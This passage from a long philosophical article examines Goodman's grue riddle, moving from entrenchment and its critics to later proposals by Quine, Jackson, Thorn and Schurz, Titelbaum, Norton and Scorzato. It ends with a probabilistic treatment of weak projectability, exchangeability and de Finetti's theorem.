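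Goodman's theory can break the tie only through inherited entrenchment. People had long sorted things by what they give off, such as light or heat, and had made predictions on that basis. A predicate that applies to such classes would be a parent of "radioactive" but not of "radinert". This is plausible, but it leaves a good deal to judgement, because any class belongs to endlessly many classes of classes, and someone has to find the well-entrenched one that separates the two predicates. A really new idea also has little record of past predictions to draw on, though that is when people most need one.

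### A community that had always projected grue

If people had always made their predictions with "grue" and "bleen", their records would contain thousands of projections of "grue" and none of "green". Even if they had examined the same emeralds as everybody else and applied the same rule, "all emeralds are grue" would override "all emeralds are green" for them, so they would expect emeralds examined after t to be blue.

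The rule cannot show before t that these people are wrong. If the emeralds examined after t turn out to be green, their hypothesis will be violated and they will have to look for another, but the same could have happened to English speakers if the emeralds had been blue. Goodman asked how people could have been so lucky as to entrench the right predicates. He answered that no luck was involved, because the well-entrenched predicates had become the right ones by being entrenched.

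Whether that is acceptable depends on what one wants from a solution. Dorst distinguishes identifying the inductions people accept from explaining why those inductions are justified, and thinks that readers usually want the second while Goodman was attempting the first. For Goodman, completing the first task left little of the second to do. The grue community is a serious difficulty for anyone who hoped the rule would give a reason to expect green emeralds that does not depend on who is asking, but it is not a counterexample to the rule as a description of English speakers' practice.

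One response is to look for a property of "green" that people in both communities would have to recognise, and Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein proposed one in 1960. They argued that a painter can represent green in a single picture with one pigment, but needs two to represent grue: green for the time before t and blue for afterwards. Goodman replied that a picture can represent things in many ways. Black and white cross-hatching could stand for grue, and then one picture would do. Ruling out cross-hatching because it is an unusual way to represent a colour relies on custom, and one might as well rely directly on the custom of talking about green things.

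Dorst considers this the hidden argument for entrenchment, and thinks Goodman would use it against other proposals too. If someone suggested a feature that separates "green" from "grue", Goodman would find an unusual reading of the suggestion on which "grue" has the feature as well. A critic who insists on the usual reading is then relying on usage to separate the two predicates.

But the same argument can be used against entrenchment. Dorst compares it with a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose somebody has never added numbers as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If so, the person should answer 5 when asked for 68 plus 57, to stay faithful to what the word meant. The answer 125 fits past usage no better. Saying that adding means counting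 two heaps of marbles together does not help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

Everything that people examined before t and correctly called green was also grue. If entrenchment belongs to classes, past projections therefore establish the entrenchment of green only if people meant green, not grue, by the word "green". Dorst concludes that, on Goodman's own assumptions, facts about which classes are entrenched are no easier to establish than facts about which classes matter in nature. The objection has force only against someone as suspicious of word meanings as Goodman was of qualitative properties. Anyone content to say that "green" means green can still apply the rule, but then has less reason to reject the shorter answer that green things really resemble one another and grue things do not. Dorst leaves open whether Goodman's suspicions are right.

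### Zabludowski's objection

The longest dispute about the rule concerned ties, where two conflicting hypotheses are equally entrenched. The rule makes both nonprojectable, so it would permit no induction at all if every hypothesis had an equally entrenched rival. In 1974 Andrzej Zabludowski argued that practically any hypothesis, including those the rule was supposed to approve, has such a rival.

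Such a problem can arise in an ordinary case. Suppose every stone examined from a certain mine has been blue, because the miners have dug up only sapphires so far, but the mine also contains an emerald nobody has seen. "All stones from this mine are blue" is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and it conflicts with "all emeralds are green". Nobody would give up the emerald hypothesis because of this conflict. Goodman's rule also favors it, because people have made far more predictions about emeralds than about stones from this mine.

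The defence would fail against a rival whose predicates were as well entrenched as "emerald" and "green". Treating entrenchment as a property of classes makes such a rival easier to construct, because even the strangest description is then as entrenched as any common word that is true of the same things. "H2O" shares the record of "water" for the same reason.

Joseph Ullian and Goodman replied in 1975 with *Bad Company*, and the defence came to depend on restricting which constructed hypotheses could count as rivals. Zabludowski answered the same year in *Good or bad, but deserved*. Others joined the debate, and *An improvement on Zabludowski's critique of Goodman's theory of projection* (1975) tried to strengthen the case against the rule. By 1980 Ullian was defending a revised ban on what he called "wanton embedding", and in 1982 Zabludowski replied that it was "revised but not secured".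 Dorst considers the attacks ingenious and the rebuttals equally brilliant. In *A Query on Entrenchment*, Creath also called the defence by Goodman and his associates ingenious, but saw a further, little-discussed obstacle to applying the theory.

Goodman's original idea was attractive because it relied on how often people had projected a predicate, which anyone could in principle look up. Even if the defence succeeds, it makes the idea less attractive by adding a rule about which rivals are artificial. That rule has to be stated without using the distinction between lawlike and accidental generalisations, because entrenchment was supposed to explain that distinction.

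### A ranking without probabilities

Some readers have hoped to explain why "green" is projectable by an inborn tendency to generalise about such colours, rather than by past usage. Goodman said that discovering such a tendency would explain how people first came to choose their predicates, but would not change his definition. Carvalho points out that the definition still need not fit every induction people accept. Biologists improved on everyday usage when they stopped counting whales as fish, and a definition of valid induction may likewise correct some accepted inductions.

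Goodman's theory sorts and ranks hypotheses by how their predicates have been projected in the past, but it does not assign them probabilities. "All emeralds are green" is projectable after ten green emeralds and also after ten thousand. Goodman allowed for degrees of projectability but had no formula for calculating them from past projections. The theory therefore cannot determine how much one more green emerald should raise our confidence that the next will be green.

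The rule also covers only generalisations with no known exceptions. In the pack where 8 of the 32 cards are green, drawing a green card and a red one violates both "all cards in this pack are green" and "all cards in this pack are red", so the rule supports no prediction about the colour of the third card. Yet the two draws change the chance that the third card is green from 8 in 32, or 25 per cent, to 7 in 30, or about 23 per cent. Describing cases like this requires comparing the probability of a prediction before and after an observation.

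## Other ways of picking out projectable predicates

Goodman relied on past usage because he thought nothing in the predicate "green" itself could separate it from "grue". Other philosophers have looked for the difference in how green things resemble one another, in how people come to examine emeralds, in what mineralogists already know, or in how complicated a theory becomes when it uses "grue". Most of these approaches rule out the grue hypothesis, but only with an assumption that a person who had always projected "grue" could dispute.

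### Quine on kinds and complements

W. V. Quine's *Natural Kinds* (1969) treats the raven paradox and the grue riddle as one problem. Quine called a predicate projectable if it is true of all and only the things of some kind, and he explained kinds by similarity. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green emerald and a blue one, even if the green and blue ones in the second pair are both grue. So green emeralds form a kind and grue emeralds do not.

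Quine responded to the raven paradox by arguing that the complement of a projectable predicate need not be projectable. The complement of a predicate is true of exactly the things the predicate is not true of, so the complement of "raven" is "non-raven". Quine's reason was that non-ravens do not resemble one another as ravens do.

Quine held that a positive case confirms a generalisation only if the generalisation's predicates are projectable, and that "not black" and "not a raven" are not. This blocks the raven paradox at its first step, where a green apple is supposed to confirm "whatever is not black is not a raven" because it is a positive case. The apple therefore confirms neither that sentence nor its equivalent, "all ravens are black", though it can still confirm "all apples are green". A black raven confirms "all ravens are black" because it is a positive case, and it confirms the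 other sentence because the two are equivalent.

Quine could therefore keep the equivalence condition, but he could not require every law to have projectable predicates. "Whatever is not black is not a raven" is as much a law as "all ravens are black", although its predicates are not projectable. He called a generalisation lawlike if it is logically equivalent to one whose predicates are both projectable.

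The proposal seems too strict if "confirms" means "raises the probability of". Suppose a zoo has forty birds that are not black, and a keeper checks them one at a time and finds no ravens. Each check makes it more probable that every raven in the zoo is black, and after the last one the keeper knows this without having looked at a raven. Quine could answer that the keeper ruled out exceptions and never projected anything. But then his restriction concerns Goodman's sense of confirmation, in which support passes to other cases, and the apple may still raise the probability that all ravens are black. Even for that kind of support, Quine's view of complements conflicts with the probability inequality that later writers used, since the inequality holds for a predicate whenever it holds for its complement.

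Quine also admitted that he could not define similarity in logical terms. He thought that people are born with standards of similarity, and that natural selection favoured standards that led to successful predictions. These standards make colour important, though it matters little in physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a natural kind is a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests, so an inborn sense of similarity is at best a rough guide to natural kinds. Quine expected science to correct it. But scientists make these corrections by induction, so they need to project some predicates before they find out which ones to project.

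### Selective confirmation

Israel Scheffler and Goodman proposed another treatment of the green apple in the raven paradox in 1972. An object selectively confirms "all F are G" if it fits it and violates the contrary hypothesis, "all F are not G". A black raven fits "all ravens are black" and violates "all ravens are not black". A green apple is not a raven, so it fits both hypotheses and does not selectively confirm that all ravens are black.

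The apple does selectively confirm "whatever is not black is not a raven", because it is a counterexample to the contrary, "whatever is not black is a raven". Equivalent hypotheses can have contraries that are not equivalent, so the same evidence can selectively confirm one hypothesis but not the other. Selective confirmation therefore violates the equivalence condition, which Quine's proposal preserves. Vincent (1975) defined selective confirmation differently, requiring the evidence to disconfirm every contrary of the hypothesis relative to that evidence.

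Selective confirmation does not help with grue, whatever its merits for ravens. An emerald examined before t and found to be green fits "all emeralds are grue" and violates "no emeralds are grue". It therefore selectively confirms the grue hypothesis just as it does the green one, so Goodman still needed entrenchment to choose between them.

### Jackson's condition

Frank Jackson argued in 1975 that we don't need a list of projectable predicates. In his view, every consistent predicate is projectable in the right circumstances, and the problem with grue comes from the circumstances in which it is projected.

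Suppose that every lobster a diner has seen was cooked and red. The diner knows that these lobsters would not have been red if nobody had cooked them, so their colour is no reason to expect lobsters in the sea to be red. In general, if the observed Fs share some feature H, and would not have been G without it, then they do not support the claim that Fs without H are G.

With emeralds, the shared feature is having been examined before t. An emerald examined last year was green, and it would still have been green if nobody had examined it before t. But it would not have been grue, because a green thing that nobody examined before t is bleen. Its being grue depends on the examination as the lobster's redness depends on the cooking, so only "green" can be projected to the other emeralds. In *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, Warren (2021) lists appeals to counterfactuals (claims about what would have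 happened otherwise) among the most popular answers to the riddle.

The main objection is that a person who projects "grue" would not accept the counterfactual, because they think the emerald would still have been grue, and therefore blue, if nobody had examined it. Observation cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about unexamined emeralds. People believe that looking at a stone does not affect its colour because this fits the laws they accept, and Goodman's question was which generalisations deserve to be treated as laws. Scorzato (2025) points out in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that Goodman regarded the problem of counterfactuals as essentially the same problem.

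Jackson's condition also allows some bad predictions, such as those about Goodman's emeroses. A green emerald examined before t would have been green without the examination, so it passes the test and supports the prediction that roses examined later will be green. Jackson and Robert Pargetter revised the condition in 1980 to exclude this case, since the emerald would not have been an emerose if it had not been examined. But if "emerose" applies to every emerald and to unexamined roses, the emerald would still have been an emerose without the examination, and the revised condition allows the bad prediction.

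Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, describe a more general way around the condition, which goes back to Scheffler. Suppose a sample consists of three green emeralds weighing exactly 2.31, 4.07 and 5.52 grams, and no other emerald has any of these weights. All three satisfy the predicate "weighs 2.31, 4.07 or 5.52 grams, or is blue", and would have satisfied it even if they had not been sampled. Yet projecting this predicate leads to the conclusion that all other emeralds are blue. The predicate mentions no date or place, so Carnap's idea of projecting only qualitative predicates does not exclude it either.

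### Random samples and natural properties

Thorn and Schurz begin with the conditions under which induction works well. They assume that every possible sample of a given size is equally likely, and that drawing one sample instead of another would not change the intrinsic properties of anything. A property is intrinsic if whether a thing has it depends only on the thing and its parts.

Suppose someone draws 100 emeralds at random from a collection of 10,000 green ones. Here "grue" means "in the sample and green, or outside it and not green". All 100 sampled emeralds are grue, but only 1 per cent of the 10,000 are, so projecting "grue" overestimates the proportion of grue emeralds by 99 percentage points. Projecting "green" gives the correct proportion of green emeralds, 100 per cent.

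Projecting green also gives accurate estimates when the emeralds are mixed in colour. Thorn and Schurz simulated a million draws for each possible proportion of things with an intrinsic property. The estimate was least accurate when the proportion was one half, and even then it was wrong by just under 4 percentage points on average. Projecting grue happens to be accurate when half the stones are green, since about half of those in the sample and half of those outside it are then grue, but someone who already knew that half the stones were green would not need the sample.

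A critic could reverse the procedure by first fixing which stones are grue and then drawing the sample, which would make grue reliable and green unreliable. Thorn and Schurz reply that this cannot happen with real emeralds if their conditions hold, because green is intrinsic. A different sample would leave the same stones green but make different stones grue. They rely on common sense and science to claim that green is intrinsic, and do not try to persuade anyone who doubts both. Their reply is close to Jackson's counterfactual, so the same critic can object to it, but random sampling adds a reason why projecting intrinsic properties usually works.

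On this account, a projectable property need not be a natural one. If a lottery assigned half the emeralds to one owner and half to another, a random sample would give a good estimate of each owner's share, although the stones in each half have nothing else in common. The only requirement is that sampling does not affect who owns which stones.

Natural properties help when samples are small. Thorn and Schurz simulated collections of a million objects grouped around eight prototypes, which served as natural kinds, with each object described by four measurements. One set of eight categories followed the clusters in the sample, while another divided one of the measurements into eight equal ranges. In small samples, the proportions of objects in the clustered categories were closer to those in the whole collection than the proportions in the equal ranges were. The advantage was small and faded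 as the samples grew. The simulations compared only two ways of sorting objects, in a world built to contain clusters, so they give limited support to Quine's idea that natural selection would favour people who sort things by similarity.

The predicate about the three weights might have been a good one to project if someone had written it down before the draw, but someone who writes it down afterwards, using the weights in the sample, has made it fit whatever the draw produced. Thorn and Schurz therefore add a rule for such cases that, roughly, forbids projecting a predicate if people know that the sampled things satisfy it only because they have a property that is much rarer outside the sample.

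This rule can exclude too much. Suppose a device takes any whole number from 0 to 1,000,000 and returns 0 or 1. Its outputs for a random sample of a thousand inputs all fit the rule "1 for even numbers, 0 for odd ones", but they also fit a rival rule that gives the opposite answer for every input outside the sample. Thorn and Schurz conclude that neither rule is projectable on the sample alone. They think people expect the even-odd pattern to continue only because of their existing beliefs about what such devices are likely to compute. So here their approach needs prior probabilities, the probabilities someone assigns before seeing the evidence.

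### Why some properties have to be special

In *Not Enough There There*, Titelbaum (2010) proved a theorem about rules for deciding which of two hypotheses the evidence favours. The theorem explains why each of these proposals needs an outside assumption.

Let a be an emerald that someone examined before t and found to be green. Let b be an emerald, either green or blue, that nobody examines before t. The evidence is that a is both green and grue, and that b is exactly one of the two. Swapping the words "green" and "grue" leaves this evidence unchanged but turns "b is green" into "b is grue". A rule that depends only on the pattern of the predicates must therefore treat the two predictions alike.

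Titelbaum proves that for any evidence and any two hypotheses that are logically independent of one another, some language can express all three so that swapping predicates exchanges the hypotheses and leaves the evidence unchanged. He lists the possible states of the world according to which of the three are true. Suppose one state makes only the first hypothesis true, while three states make only the second true. He splits the single state into three by adding an irrelevant detail, such as a digit of something's weight. He then pairs off the states and defines new predicates so that swapping them exchanges the members of each pair. A rule that treats all predicates alike can therefore never favour one hypothesis over the other.

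Suppose, for example, that someone learns only that an unknown number from 1 to 10 is at most 5. If all ten numbers were equally likely beforehand, the number is now odd with probability 3/5 and from 4 to 7 with probability 2/5. But if 4 and 5 each started out three times as likely as any other number, these probabilities become 5/9 and 6/9, so the number is more likely to be from 4 to 7 than to be odd. The evidence rules out the numbers from 6 to 10, but it does not determine how likely the remaining numbers are relative to one another.

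The theorem leaves open that green is better than grue, since a rule can favour green if it comes with a list of special properties or a preferred language. Titelbaum also argues that people would already need such a list to learn one from evidence, because without it they could not tell which lists the evidence favours. He considers the reply that people could adjust their list and their judgements about evidence to each other until the two agree, much as Goodman described for rules and accepted inferences. If the list people end up with depends on where they started, the evidence alone has not settled which list to use. If everybody ends up with the same list, the procedure must have favoured some properties from the beginning.

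Titelbaum finds it implausible that people could work out the list by reasoning alone. He also rejects the idea that evidence favours hypotheses in accordance with a list nobody can know, because Copernicus's supporters could tell that the evidence favoured their view even though they were wrong about many basic properties. He concludes that what evidence favours depends partly on the person, for instance on their prior probabilities. Someone who thinks reason alone can show that green is special could still reject this conclusion, and Titelbaum admits he cannot prove them wrong. But they would have to explain how reason does this for all properties, not just for grue.

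### Local facts

John Norton, a philosopher of science, denies that there is a universal rule of induction. According to his material theory of induction, facts about a particular subject justify the inductions people make about it. For example, a few samples of bismuth that melt at 271 °C justify the conclusion that all bismuth does, because samples of a chemical element generally have the same melting point. A few samples of wax that melt at 91 °C don't justify the corresponding conclusion, even though the argument has the same form, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

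Traces of chromium or vanadium make emeralds green, but no comparable fact connects their colour with the date they were first examined. On this view, whether a predicate is projectable depends on background knowledge D. This fits the examples of the blackcurrant sweets and the green cards, where the same predicate is projectable in one setting but not in another.

But people learned the licensing facts by induction too. All the evidence that samples of an element agree in their melting points also fits the hypothesis that they agree until t and then differ. Ruling this out requires a further fact, which also rests on induction. Norton accepts this and holds that inductions in different fields support one another, with none on which all the others rest. That seems a fair description of science, but Titelbaum's argument about mutual adjustment applies to it, because a community that projected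 "grue" could have a network of facts that support one another equally well. Scorzato objects instead that Norton does not identify the assumptions scientists leave unstated when they choose between laws.

### Proposals from 2025

Scorzato's approach starts from the idea that scientists prefer theories that assume less. But the length of a theory depends on the language in which it is stated. Someone could define a symbol Ξ as the total amount by which the world departs from a complicated theory, and then state the theory as "Ξ = 0". Scorzato sees this as a general form of Goodman's trick, and he blocks it by restricting what counts as a direct measurement.

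Scorzato argues that a direct measurement gives a value with a margin of error that has no gaps. A thermometer may show 20 °C give or take one degree, but a single reading never shows "either 20 or 30, give or take one". Suppose someone first examines a green emerald at about time t, with a clock that may be a minute fast or slow. The colour reading covers a narrow range of greens. In terms of grue and bleen, that range splits into two separate parts, because the stone is grue if the time was before t and bleen if it was later. People who report that an emerald is grue have therefore measured its colour and the time and inferred that it is grue. A theory about grue must include this inference among its assumptions, which makes it longer than a theory about green. Since both theories fit all the observations so far, he rejects the longer one.

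Grue can also be hard to apply long after t. If nobody recorded when a stone was first examined, people can see that it is green but cannot tell whether it is grue.

A critic might propose an instrument that detects grue directly. Scorzato replies that it would either be less precise than ordinary instruments or have to respond to some new physical quantity, which would again make the theory longer. This is a better answer than appealing to definitions, because building an instrument is much harder than coining a word. But whether a range has gaps depends on which results count as close together, and Scorzato allows each theory to have its own directly measurable quantities. The choice of those quantities plays the same role as Titelbaum's list of special properties. Also, no one can calculate the length of the shortest possible statement of a real theory, so scientists have to estimate it.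 Scorzato offers the rule as a description of the theories scientists accept, and does not claim that simpler theories are more likely to be true.

Another proposal from 2025 tests predictions instead of predicates. Suppose someone predicts, "We will see a black kite if and only if Senegal win their qualifying match", and both happen. The prediction is correct but arbitrary, because the evidence for the kite is unrelated to the evidence for the result. A prediction of this form counts as arbitrary if some of the evidence establishes only the first half and some establishes only the second.

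"All emeralds are grue" implies that there is a green emerald if and only if there is an emerald that someone examined before t. Once someone examines an emerald before t, both sides of this biconditional are true. But the prediction is arbitrary, because people learn that the stone is green by looking at it and that the time is before t from a calendar. "All emeralds are green" implies that there is a grue emerald if and only if there is one that someone examined before t. This prediction is not arbitrary, because nobody can establish that a stone is grue without also establishing that the time is before t.

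That last step depends on how people get their evidence. Thorn and Schurz had already described someone whose sensor shows whether a stone is grue, and who learns only later that the stone was examined before t and works out that it is green. They raised this case against an earlier proposal by Wolfgang Freitag, but it is also a problem here. The sensor establishes that the stone is grue without establishing the date, so the green hypothesis now makes the arbitrary prediction. Yet this person has the same reason as anyone else to expect green emeralds. The test also counts "all jays are blue and all mailboxes are red" as making an arbitrary prediction, although each half passes separately, so the test has to be applied to the parts of a hypothesis before the whole.

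### Testing predicates before the data arrive

Quine's and Norton's approaches can guide a prediction before anyone examines an emerald, as long as people already know which things form kinds or which facts govern the colour of minerals. Jackson's condition can also be checked in advance, by considering whether the way of collecting emeralds could give them the property in question. Thorn and Schurz explicitly judge whether a predicate is reliable before the draw, although their extra rule for predicates made up afterwards can be applied only once the sample has been drawn.

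The other proposals are less useful before there is any evidence. Scorzato can compare the complexity of two theories in advance, but needs observations to compare their accuracy. Whether a prediction is arbitrary depends on the evidence for it, so that test cannot be applied in advance. People can work out beforehand what would selectively confirm a hypothesis, but this does not distinguish green from grue.

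Even the tests that work before any data arrive do not determine how much one green emerald should raise the probability that the next is green. Prior probabilities determine this, and people can have them in advance too, but such priors can also favour grue.

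## Weak projectability as a probability inequality

People who reason with prior probabilities can test whether a property is projectable, without first deciding which predicates are special, by asking whether learning that one thing has the property makes it more probable that another does. Weak projectability is a cautious version of this test. Its history begins with Carnap's reply to Goodman's 1946 note.

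### From Carnap's definition to an axiom

In *A Query on Confirmation*, Goodman used the word "projectible" without defining it, and asked for a general way to tell projectible predicates from others. Carnap (1947), in *On the application of inductive logic*, defined a property as projectible if a higher frequency of it in an observed sample always makes it more probable that an unobserved individual has it. For example, if "red" is projectible, drawing seven red marbles out of ten from a bowl makes the next one more likely to be red than drawing three would. Groves adopts this definition because Goodman did not dispute it.

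The definition works only for samples of the same size. In its general form, Laplace's rule gives the next case a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k positive cases out of n. After one red marble out of one, the probability that the next marble is red is 2/3. After 99 red marbles out of 100, it is 100/102, or about 98 per cent, although the frequency of red is lower in the larger sample.

In a sample of one, the frequency is either 1 or 0, so Carnap's definition compares the probability that the next case is positive after a positive case with its probability after a negative one. In the copper example, the probability that the next piece conducts is 5/6 after one that conducts. After one that does not, only the hypothesis that each piece has a 1/2 chance remains possible, so the probability is 1/2. The starting probability of 3/4 is a weighted average of these two, since 3/4 × 5/6 + 1/4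 × 1/2 = 3/4. Because an average lies between the numbers that go into it, a positive case raises the probability above its starting value exactly when it leaves that probability higher than a negative case would. For samples of one, Carnap's definition is therefore equivalent to the rule that one positive case makes the next more probable.

Carnap made this rule an axiom, instantial relevance, in a system of inductive logic that appeared after his death in 1970. Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, restates it. Let E be a record of the properties of some individuals, and let a and b be two individuals that E does not mention. Then

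pr(b is F, given a is F and E) > pr(b is F, given E)

In Maher's example, evidence that one bird is white makes it more probable that another bird is white. Carnap applied the axiom only to basic properties that concern a single respect, such as colour or shape. This excludes grue, which combines colour with time.

Groves distinguishes three versions of the axiom. The inequality can be strict, allow equality, or be reversed, so that one case makes the next less probable. The reversed version suits the blackcurrant sweets in a tube with a fixed mixture of flavours. Logicians have mostly studied the version that allows equality.

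In *Probability captures the logic of scientific confirmation* (2004), Maher used the strict inequality, without background knowledge, to define absolute projectability. The word "absolute" distinguishes it from his other notion, which concerns projecting a property from one kind of thing to another.

### The weak and strong forms

Afshar and Sunehag added background knowledge D to Maher's inequality and distinguished two forms of it:

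- Strong projectability: pr(b is ψ, given a is ψ and D) > pr(b is ψ, given D)
- Weak projectability: pr(b is ψ, given a is ψ and D) ≥ pr(b is ψ, given D)

Here a and b are any two objects, and D leaves open whether either of them is ψ. The predicate ψ can be simple, like "black", or a combination, like "black or not a raven". Under the strong form, finding that one object is ψ always makes it more probable that another is, while the weak form requires only that it never makes this less probable.

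Afshar and Sunehag justify the rule by appealing to the uniformity of nature. Learning that a is ψ increases the proportion of observed things that are ψ. If a sample probably resembles its population, people should then raise their estimate of how many things in the population are ψ. If this argument supports either form of the rule, it supports the strong form, which implies the weak one. A proof that assumes only the weak form covers more probability distributions.

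Neither form can hold for every possible D. If D includes the fact that none of the other objects is a raven if the first one is, then learning that the first object is a raven makes the probability that the second one is a raven zero. Afshar and Sunehag therefore allow D to contain only facts about single objects, such as "object 3 is a raven" or "object 5 is either black or not a raven". This excludes "either object 3 or object 5 is a raven", which links two objects. They looked for a permitted D that would make the rule unreasonable and found none.

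The rule has to hold for every permitted D, which makes it more demanding than it looks. Imagine a village with three shops and burglars who rarely have time for more than two of them. On a given night, let the probabilities be these:

| Shops burgled | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Exactly one | 12% (4% for each shop) |
| Exactly two | 24% (8% for each pair) |
| All three | 4% |

Each shop has a 24 per cent chance of a burglary (4 + 8 + 8 + 4), and the chance that both shops in a given pair are burgled is 12 per cent (8 + 4). So a burglary at one shop raises the probability of a burglary at another from 24 to 50 per cent, and the inequality holds when D is empty. Now let D be the fact that burglars broke into the baker's. Given D, the probability of a burglary at the butcher's is 50 per cent. If burglars also broke into the grocer's, that probability falls to 4/12, or 33 per cent.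 These probabilities therefore violate weak projectability, although D is a plain fact about one shop.

Restricting D keeps links between objects out of the background knowledge but not out of the prior. In the two-company example, D is empty, yet the inequality fails because the companies' rivalry is already built into the prior. Afshar and Sunehag accept that a prior can have the same effect as background knowledge, and they regard rules of induction as restrictions on priors. Weak projectability rules out this prior, but an investor who thinks the two companies compete for the same customers has good reason to hold it, so the rule cannot be a requirement of rationality in every case.

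### What the inequality means

Multiplying both sides of the weak inequality by pr(a is ψ, given D) gives

pr(a and b are both ψ, given D) ≥ pr(a is ψ, given D) × pr(b is ψ, given D)

The right-hand side is the probability that a and b would both be ψ if the two cases were independent, so weak projectability requires that they not be negatively correlated. This form of the inequality is symmetric in a and b, so if learning that a is ψ does not lower the probability that b is, then learning that b is ψ does not lower the probability that a is.

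Three earlier examples illustrate the possibilities:

| Example | Probability of both | Product of the two probabilities | Difference | Forms that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pieces of copper conduct | 10/16 | 9/16 | +1/16 | Strong and weak |
| Two men in a room are third sons | 1/100 | 1/100 | 0 | Weak only |
| Two rival companies grow | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 | Neither |

The predicate "is a third son", from Goodman's example, satisfies weak projectability but is not projectable. The strong form is closer to what Goodman meant by projectability.

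### A predicate and its complement

Weak projectability holds for ψ exactly when it holds for not-ψ. To prove this, let p be the probability that a is ψ, q the probability that b is ψ, and x the probability that both are, all given D. The probability that neither is ψ is 1 − p − q + x. Subtracting (1 − p)(1 − q), the product of the separate probabilities of not-ψ, leaves x − pq, which is also the difference for ψ. So if one difference is zero or more, the other is too. In the copper example, the probability that neither piece conducts is 1/2 × 1/4 = 2/16, and the product of the separate probabilities is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the difference is again 1/16.

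If finding a raven makes it more probable that the next object is a raven, then finding a non-raven must make it more probable that the next is a non-raven. Defining projectability by the inequality is therefore incompatible with Quine's view that "raven" is projectable and "non-raven" is not.

The two increases can differ greatly in size, though. Suppose any object has a 1 in 100 chance of being a raven, and any two objects have a 1 in 1,000 chance of both being ravens. Finding a raven raises the probability that the next object is a raven from 1 to 10 per cent. Finding a non-raven raises the probability that the next is a non-raven from 99 to about 99.09 per cent. The first increase is 99 times the second, so someone with these probabilities could easily think that non-ravens give no support to one another. Quine bases his view on the claim that non-ravens do not resemble each other. That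 claim can still be correct, since the inequality does not depend on resemblance.

Pollock, in *The Logic of Projectibility*, reached a result closer to Quine's position, but about whole generalisations. Roughly, he counts a conditional as projectible if its positive instances confirm the corresponding generalisation. He proved that a conditional can be projectible when its contrapositive is not, and offered this as a solution to the raven paradox. "If it is a raven, it is black" could be projectible even if "if it is not black, it is not a raven" is not. This does not contradict the result about complements, because that result compares a single predicate with its negation, while contraposition negates two predicates and swaps them.

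### Exchangeability

Whether the inequality holds depends on the prior. One common assumption, exchangeability, almost guarantees it when there are many objects and none has been observed. A probability distribution is exchangeable if swapping the names of the objects changes no probabilities. For three marbles, the sequences red-red-blue, red-blue-red and blue-red-red must be equally probable. Exchangeable draws need not be independent. The probabilities about copper are exchangeable, for example, even though each piece that conducts makes it more probable that the next will.

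*Predicate Exchangeability and Language Invariance in Pure Inductive Logic* (2013) treats exchangeability as widely enough accepted in inductive logic to be a standing assumption, but the assumption is not always appropriate. Groves takes a counterexample from Jon Williamson, in which a score starts at 0, rises by 1 when a fair coin lands heads, and falls by 1 when it lands tails. Each toss is recorded as "blue" if the resulting score is 0 or more and "red" if it is below 0. The sequence red-blue-blue has probability 1/8 because it requires tails, heads and heads. The sequence blue-red-blue is impossible, since a first blue puts the score at 1 and a single toss cannot take it below 0. Carnap gave the more ordinary example of rain, which is more frequent on days that follow rain, so the order of weather observations matters.

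According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), Bruno de Finetti, the mathematician whose theorem made exchangeability important, saw it as an inductive assumption that people may or may not make about a particular subject, not as a requirement of rationality.

Exchangeability alone does not ensure weak projectability. Afshar and Sunehag imagine a camp of 100 captives who know that 10 of them, chosen at random, will be executed. Each captive's chance of being chosen is 10/100. Once the guards have picked one, the chance for each of the others falls to 9/99. The probabilities are exchangeable, since every group of 10 is equally likely, but one case lowers the probability of another. The information that exactly 10 will be executed links the captives to one another, so it cannot be part of a permitted D. However, a prior that gives nearly all its probability to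 a total of 10 would have almost the same effect.

In a large population, however, this effect has to be small. Suppose there are N exchangeable objects, each ψ with probability p, and let c be the difference between the probability that two of them are both ψ and p². The variance of the number of ψ objects (a measure of how uncertain that number is) equals

N × p(1 − p) + N(N − 1) × c

A variance cannot be negative, so c is at least −p(1 − p)/(N − 1). Dividing by p shows that learning that one object is ψ can lower the probability that another is ψ by at most (1 − p)/(N − 1). For the captives this limit is 0.9/99, or about 0.009, which is exactly the drop from 10/100 to 9/99. They reach the limit because their total is fixed, so its variance is zero. With a million objects, the fall can be at most about one in a million.

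So an exchangeable prior over a large population comes very close to satisfying weak projectability before any observations, but it can violate the rule badly once few objects remain unobserved. Suppose the guards have announced the fates of 98 of the 100 captives, and nine of those 98 will die. The tenth must be one of the last two, so each has a 1/2 chance of dying. Learning that one of them was picked reduces the other's chance to zero.

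### De Finetti's representation

If the sequence of objects is endless, the largest possible fall is zero, and de Finetti's theorem gives the exact size of the gain. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains the theorem for endless exchangeable sequences in which every case is either positive or negative. For any particular series of n results, of which k are positive,

pr(the series) = ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) dμ(θ)

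Here θ is a number from 0 to 1, and μ is a probability distribution over its possible values. People whose probabilities are exchangeable reason as if every object independently had the same unknown chance θ of being ψ, and μ describes their uncertainty about θ. Conversely, any choice of μ produces exchangeable probabilities. In the copper example, μ gives probability 1/2 to θ = 1 and probability 1/2 to θ = 1/2.

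The effect of one case follows in three steps.

1. With one result, which is positive, the formula gives pr(a is ψ) = E(θ), the average value of θ under μ.
2. With two results, both positive, it gives pr(a and b are both ψ) = E(θ²), the average value of θ². This equals E(θ)² + Var(θ), where Var(θ) is the variance of θ.
3. Dividing the second by the first gives pr(b is ψ, given a is ψ) = E(θ) + Var(θ)/E(θ).

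Since b started with probability E(θ), the gain is Var(θ)/E(θ). The gain is never negative, so weak projectability holds. It is zero only if μ puts all its probability on a single value of θ, so the strong form holds for anyone who is at all uncertain about θ.

If μ is uniform, so that every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average of θ is 1/2 and its variance is 1/12. The gain is 1/12 divided by 1/2, or 1/6, so one positive case raises the probability that the next is positive from 1/2 to 2/3. For the copper, the average is 3/4 and the variance is 1/16, so the gain is 1/12 and the probability rises from 3/4 to 5/6, as before.

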